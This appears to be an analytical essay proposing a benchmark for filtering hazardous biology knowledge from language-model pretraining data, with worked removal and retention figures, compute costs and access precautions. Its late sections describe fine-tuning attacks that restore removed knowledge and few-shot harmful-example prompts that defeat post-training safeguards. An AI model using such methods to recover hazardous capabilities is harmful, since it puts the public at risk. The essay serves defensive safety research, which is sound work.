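Suppose an unfiltered model scores 45% on both tests, where guessing earns 25%, and two invented filters give these results:

| | Hazard test | Benign test | Removal | Retention |
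|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 30% | 41% | 75% | 80% |
| Filter B | 37% | 44% | 40% | 95% |

Filter A removes more and filter B retains more, so neither is better outright. A third filter with 35% removal and 85% retention would be worse than B on both counts. The benchmark should therefore report a frontier, the set of filters that no other filter beats on both scores. Averaging the two scores would give a single ranking, but the winner would depend on the weights. With equal weights, A wins by 77.5 to 67.5. If retention counts three times as much as removal, B wins by about 81 to 79. A company that releases its models' parameters might prefer A, while one that can monitor its users might prefer B.

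The same calculation on the four filter combinations that O'Brien and colleagues tested shows how much the frontier depends on the hazard test.

| Filter, first 500 billion tokens | Filter, last 50 billion | Removal, multiple choice | Removal, full answers | Retention, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist only | Blocklist only | 42% | 105% | 91% |
| Blocklist only | Both steps | 50% | 84% | 99% |
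| Both steps | Both steps | 43% | 93% | 95% |
| Both steps | Blocklist only | 35% | 98% | 91% |

The combination in the second row beats the other three on both scores with multiple choice, but it removes the least with full answers, so there is then a trade-off between the two scores. Removal can exceed 100% because a model can score slightly below chance. The choice of questions alone gives each removal figure a standard error of roughly 10 percentage points, so most of these differences could be noise. A benchmark should publish results in both formats and draw the trade-off frontier with error bars.

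Each filter also has an adjustable threshold, so entrants should submit two or three settings. The organisers could fix the share of tokens that each setting deletes, as Rathi and Radford did. They also reduced each classifier's frontier to one number, the area under it relative to the area for the unfiltered models. This is convenient for a leaderboard, but it doesn't show where on the frontier a filter does well.

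A filter can do serious damage in a few subjects while barely changing the average score on the benign test. If it reduced a model to guessing on two of MMLU's 57 subjects, from 45% to 25%, the average would fall by only 0.7 points. O'Brien and colleagues therefore reported 53 subjects unrelated to the filter separately from high-school and college biology. A benchmark should do the same, because the damage is most likely to occur in subjects close to the hazard.

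### WMDP as the hazard test

WMDP is the obvious hazard test because most researchers in this area already use it. It has 1,273 biology questions and 408 chemistry questions, according to *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025). It also has a section on cyberattacks. The biology section covers six areas, including bioweapons, viral vectors and techniques for rebuilding viruses from their genes.

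WMDP tests knowledge that is close to dangerous without being dangerous itself. One question is about which viral vector can carry genes into both dividing and non-dividing cells, a fact also useful in gene therapy. A low score therefore suggests that a model lacks the background for more dangerous work. The test doesn't measure whether a model can plan an experiment or work out why one failed. A filter could also remove the facts WMDP tests while leaving in practical advice that matters more.

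Its other well-known weakness is that a model can often guess the answer from the options. Llama 3.3 70B chose correctly 55% of the time without seeing the questions. On the 405 biology questions that three models could all guess this way, O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored 73% and their two main filtered models scored 49% and 57%. A floor of 25% is therefore too low for the full test. If a model could score 35% through such guessing alone, the share of the above-floor score removed by their strictest filter would rise from 46% to 72%.

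A benchmark could avoid most of this problem by using only the 868 questions that remained after the screening. It could also test each model on the answer options without the questions and use that score as the floor.

A filtered model might also do badly on WMDP because the filter deleted examples of multiple-choice questions from its training data. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning an unfiltered and a filtered model on about 99,000 such questions. Both gained about two points, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the gap. The check takes little compute, and organisers could repeat it for every entry.

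WMDP's chemistry section has only 408 questions, so at 40% accuracy its standard error is 2.4 points, compared with 1.4 points for the full biology section. WMDP came out in March 2024, after the last crawl in DCLM-Pool, so its questions can't have leaked into that pool.

### The pool and the replacement text

The candidate pool has to contain the hazardous knowledge. In early experiments, Rathi and Radford found that even their 1.8-billion-parameter models did poorly on medical tests after training on FineWeb, a general web dataset. They switched to FineWeb-Edu to get enough biomedical text. O'Brien and colleagues made scientific papers 23% of their final training stage for the same reason.

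A raw crawl would make a poor pool because a hazard filter that also deleted spam would produce a more capable model, and its retention score would overstate its precision. The organisers could run a quality filter first and give every entrant the same output. They should also remove near-copies, because deleting a dangerous page achieves little if the same text survives under a different header. The public deduplicated version of DCLM-Baseline that O'Brien and colleagues used would be suitable and, unlike CommonPool, doesn't shrink as links die.

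The rule for replacing deleted text affects both scores, so the organisers have to fix it. They could set aside a reserve of documents from the same source, shuffle it once and publish the order. Each filter would also run over the reserve, and the documents that passed would replace the deleted text in that order. Entrants who wanted to use harmless biology instead could enter a separate track, where the choice of replacement text counted as part of the method. Separate tracks would show whether an entry did well because of its filter or its replacement text.

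Token filters need a different entry format, because a list of documents to keep can't show which passages to filter within a document. Entrants could mark those passages, and the fixed training code would either mask the loss on them or remove them. For a fair comparison, every model should learn from the same number of unmarked tokens. This gives token filters slightly more compute, since the model still processes the marked positions.

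### How large the models must be

A benchmark can't measure a filter's effect if the model wouldn't have learned the hazardous knowledge from unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered model until it passed 50% on WMDP's public biology questions, then used the rest of their compute for filtering experiments. A benchmark should also train the unfiltered model first and check how far above chance it scores.

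That margin determines how precisely anyone can measure removal. If each score has an independent standard error of s, then

standard error of removal ≈ s × √(1 + (1 − removal)²) / (H₀ − chance)

Suppose s is 1.6 points and a filter removes half of the knowledge. If the unfiltered model scores 18 points above chance, the standard error of removal is about 10 percentage points. If it scores 9 points above chance, the standard error is about 20 percentage points, and researchers could hardly use the benchmark to tell a good filter from a mediocre one.

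DCLM's 7B-1x scale may be only just large enough. Models at this scale train on 138 billion tokens, a quarter of what O'Brien and colleagues used. The one trained on DCLM-Baseline scored 38.3 on MMLU, compared with 44.9 for their unfiltered model, and its hazard score would probably be lower too. One baseline run would show whether the scale is large enough.

At smaller scales, the loss on hazard-related text gives a clearer signal than test accuracy. Rathi and Radford measured it on PubMed articles for medicine, bioRxiv articles for biology, and papers from arXiv and the philosophy archive PhilPapers for everything else. They had Claude remove articles that belonged in another group, then removed unrelated tokens. But loss also reflects vocabulary and writing style, so a higher loss doesn't always mean less usable knowledge. Rathi and Radford point out that this measure also favours loss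 masking, because masking directly stops a model from practising the predictions that the loss measures. A benchmark that accepts token filters should therefore confirm loss results with test questions.

Rathi and Radford found the same general pattern with full answers as with multiple choice, but full answers give a narrower range of scores. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored 11 points above chance on full answers, compared with 18 on multiple choice, and the best of six public models they tested reached only 49.8% on full answers. Recording the probability of the correct answer, which helps rank quality filters at small scale, might recover some of the signal.

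With a harmless stand-in such as medicine, small models can learn enough of the subject for the benchmark to measure their knowledge, and the organisers can publish everything. But medicine is probably far more common in training data than hazardous biology. Rathi and Radford's classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, and a filter that is good at removing a common subject may be bad at finding a rare one. A narrow specialty such as veterinary dentistry would be more realistically rare, but a small model might learn too little of it for the filter's effect to show.

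### What a round would cost

Training on the output of five filters with three seeds each at 7B-1x would take

5 × 3 × 3,700 = 55,500 H100 hours

The removal formula also requires an unfiltered baseline. Training that baseline with three seeds brings the total to 66,600 hours, or about $133,000 at an assumed price of $2 an hour. For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues did all their pretraining under a compute contract worth $476,000. Testing every filter at a second threshold would add 55,500 hours.

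Running the filters also takes compute. O'Brien and colleagues filtered about 550 billion tokens in about a day and a half on 80 H100s, or up to 2,900 H100 hours. That is around 18% of the H100 hours needed to train one of their models, although they estimate that the whole filtering pipeline used only 0.83% as many operations as training. The two figures probably differ because the chips were idle for much of the run. At the same rate, filtering enough text for a 7B-1x run would take around 700 H100 hours.

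Even this budget gives limited precision. If hazard scores vary by 2 points between seeds, three runs per filter can reliably separate two filters only when their scores differ by about 3.3 points. If the unfiltered model scores 18 points above chance, the filters would have to differ by about 18 percentage points in the share of that margin they remove. Such a benchmark could distinguish a weak filter from a strong one, but it couldn't rank the four combinations in the table above.

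### Scoring filters on labelled documents

A tier that uses less compute could skip training and test whether each filter flags the right documents. O'Brien and colleagues built a suitable test set of 30,330 documents, of which 10,809 contain knowledge they wanted to remove. Most of the original labelled documents were scientific papers, so the researchers had a language model rewrite many of them as lectures, exams and articles, and added web pages that another model had labelled. A filter could process the whole set in minutes.

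The proportion of hazardous documents in such a set strongly affects the results. Of the documents that the blocklist flagged, 44% were hazardous in the full set and 58% when the labelled web pages were excluded. On the web, the blocklist flagged 8.4% of documents, so if one page in 200 were hazardous, at most about 6% of the flagged pages would be hazardous. A detection tier should therefore also run each filter on an ordinary sample of the pool and report how much it deletes.

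Recall, the share of hazardous documents that a filter catches, is easy to misread as well. Suppose 1,000 documents explain the same dangerous technique. A filter with 98% recall leaves 20 of them in the training data, and one with 99% recall leaves 10. Recall differs by only one percentage point, but a model trained with the first filter sees twice as many documents explaining the technique. Recall also weights all documents equally, though one clear textbook chapter may teach a model more than ten news stories.

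It is still unclear whether detection accuracy predicts what a trained model knows. It did for Rathi and Radford's six classifiers when all of them deleted the same share of tokens, but not when Chen and colleagues added a more accurate second classifier. Two further experiments by Rathi and Radford suggest when accuracy is likely to be predictive. They flipped some of their best classifier's labels at random and found that even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. They also found that stricter filtering moves models closer to the best available trade-off as the models get larger, although it reduces general performance somewhat. They conclude that an inaccurate classifier can still make a good filter if its developer sets it to delete aggressively and has enough compute.

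Detection accuracy at a single threshold is therefore a poor way to compare filters. It should work better to compare them when each deletes the same share of the text. Even then, a classifier that detects text about a subject may miss text that teaches a model the subject, which is what the filter is meant to remove. Rathi and Radford note that some text may help a model without openly containing the knowledge.

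The detection tier makes sense as an entrance test, because there is no need to train models on data from filters that miss obviously hazardous documents. After each round, organisers could check whether the two tiers rank the remaining filters in the same order. Five filters would give only ten pairs to compare, so it would take several rounds to learn how far to trust the detection tier.

### The risk of pointing to dangerous text

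Publishing the results could help people find the material the filters are meant to remove. DataComp's entry format would be unsafe here because an entry lists what to keep, so anyone with the pool could remove the listed documents and be left with those the winning filter judged most dangerous. Publishing a classifier creates the same problem, since a user can run it over any crawl and keep whatever it flags.

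How much this would add to the risk is uncertain. The documents are already on the open web, and someone with the skill to use them could probably find many by searching. But a good filter would save that person from having to look through hundreds of millions of pages.

Restricting access is the simplest precaution. WMDP shares its collection of biology papers only with people who register, and O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents their filter removed. These restrictions discourage casual misuse, but a registered user can pass on a copy.

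A trusted host offers more protection. Entrants would submit their filters as code, and a body such as a government AI institute would run them, train the models and return only the scores. The host would have to pay for all the training, and entrants would find it hard to work out why a filter had failed. Outsiders would also lose the ability to rerun the comparison, which is one of the main benefits of DataComp and DCLM. The best compromise is probably a fully public contest on a stand-in subject, followed by a hosted contest on the real hazard for the few filters that do well.

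### Overfitting to one hazard test

Existing hazard filters already draw on the material used to test them, and a leaderboard would encourage more of this. An entrant could delete every document that contains a technical term from WMDP's public questions and get a high removal score while keeping documents on equally dangerous topics that WMDP doesn't cover.

Held-out questions are the standard defence, but they would have to come from different source papers and cover different topics. They are also expensive to write. According to O'Brien and colleagues, WMDP's developers spent more than $200,000 on its questions and datasets. A language model could draft new questions more cheaply, though experts would still have to check them. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, but those papers came from WMDP's own collection. The host should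 also run the held-out test on every entry, since DataComp's secret test sets seem to have helped little once entrants could choose their own tests.

With stand-in subjects, organisers could also test the method for building a filter. Entrants would submit a program that builds a filter from a written description of a subject and a few hundred examples. The host would then run the program on a subject the entrants hadn't seen. Entrants couldn't rely on a hand-made list of virology terms, so they would need a method that works across subjects.

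### Disputed boundaries

Experts disagree about which knowledge is dangerous enough to remove, and even a harmless subject has unclear boundaries. Rathi and Radford's definition of medicine includes virology, neurology and human physiology but leaves out psychiatry, epidemiology and pregnancy. A filter built on another reasonable definition would lose points on a benchmark that used theirs.

The problem is worse for knowledge that has both harmful and beneficial uses. A reply to *On excluding dangerous information from training* objects that a model with no cybersecurity knowledge will write insecure code. This is a strong objection, because filtering out that subject could make software written with the model easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues avoided drawing a boundary by using WMDP performance as their target, and they acknowledge that a real deployment would need a more careful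 definition.

A benchmark can keep these disputes from deciding the ranking, even if it can't settle them. Several experts could label the same documents, and the detection tier could score filters only on the documents where the experts agree. For trained models, the organisers could report results on disputed subjects separately and leave them out of the ranking. These subjects would include virology and medical genetics, which O'Brien and colleagues left out of their benign biology score because both overlap with WMDP.

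### Laboratories' private data and larger models

Large AI companies train on private and licensed text as well as the public web, so a filter's scores on DCLM text won't carry over to their models unchanged. The filters' ranking might still hold, and organisers could test this by repeating a round on a second pool, such as one with many more scientific papers.

Model size is harder to deal with. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, but they warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. A commenter on O'Brien's post worries that a clever model could work out the missing knowledge from general physics and chemistry. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 138 billion tokens probably can't do either, so a benchmark at that size wouldn't detect these problems.

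A shared protocol would still help, because a company could run it on its own pool and publish only the removal, the retention and the share of text deleted. These figures would reveal little about the company's data, and they might help explain why OpenAI's results differed from those of O'Brien's team.

### Fine-tuning and retrieval

A low hazard score right after pretraining doesn't show how the model will behave once someone fine-tunes it or gives it a search tool. This matters most for models with public parameters, because anyone can continue their training. The benchmark should therefore include a fixed follow-up test, which can take most of its settings from O'Brien and colleagues' experiments. They fine-tuned each model on 305 million tokens of WMDP's biology papers, with a batch size of 16 and a learning rate of 0.00002. Two of the four runs changed all the parameters and two changed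 only a small added set. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two H200 chips. If that is the time for one run, it adds about 1% to the compute needed to train a 7B-1x model.

The organisers could then recalculate removal from the fine-tuned model's score. A filter that removes 50% at first and 40% after fine-tuning may be better than one that falls from 60% to 10%. A second fine-tuning run on harmless text would also be worthwhile, because ordinary users fine-tune models too. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, their filtered models' hazard scores didn't change, but the safeguards they had added after training quickly stopped working.

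Retrieval should not affect the ranking, because filtered models can still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. The organisers should still publish an open-book score, measured by giving the model a passage that contains the answer to each question. Otherwise, readers might assume that a high removal score means a model is safe even with web access.

The rankings also shouldn't guide the choice of a toxicity filter. O'Brien and colleagues tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model that another team had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. It resisted fine-tuning attacks only slightly better than its unfiltered counterpart, and prompts with examples of harmful answers succeeded against it more often. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can keep out precise facts, which come from a small number of documents, but not general tendencies such as rudeness or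 a willingness to help with harmful requests.

### A minimal version

Existing public models and data could support a modest first version in four steps:

1. **Test the scoring on models that already exist.** O'Brien and colleagues released an unfiltered 6.9-billion-parameter model and five filtered ones, all with the same recipe and training budget. The most lenient filter deleted only 0.94% of documents in the main training stage, while the strictest deleted 8.4%. A hazard test that can't separate these two is no use for ranking filters, and finding out requires no training.
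2. **Hold a public round on medicine at DCLM's 1B-1x scale.** The pool would be the deduplicated DCLM text, and every filter would delete the same share of tokens. The five entries could be a keyword list, a document classifier, a token classifier and two controls. One control deletes text at random and should remove almost no medical knowledge. The other deletes biology and medicine indiscriminately and should have poor retention. With an unfiltered baseline and three seeds each, this takes 18 runs and about 4,300 H100 hours. The scores would be the losses on medical, biological and unrelated papers.
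3. **Score the same filters on labelled documents.** This would give a first indication of whether the detection tier puts them in the same order as training does.
4. **Repeat the closest comparison on hazardous biology at 7B-1x, through a trusted host.** Two filters and a baseline with three seeds each would take 33,300 H100 hours. The tests would be the screened WMDP questions in both formats, a set of held-out questions and the fixed fine-tuning test.

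The whole plan needs about 37,600 hours of pretraining, a little over half of what five filters and a baseline would take at 7B-1x. Its last step compares only one pair of filters. If their ranking clearly reversed between the medical and biological rounds, the organisers would have good reason not to choose hazard filters using only the round that needs less compute.
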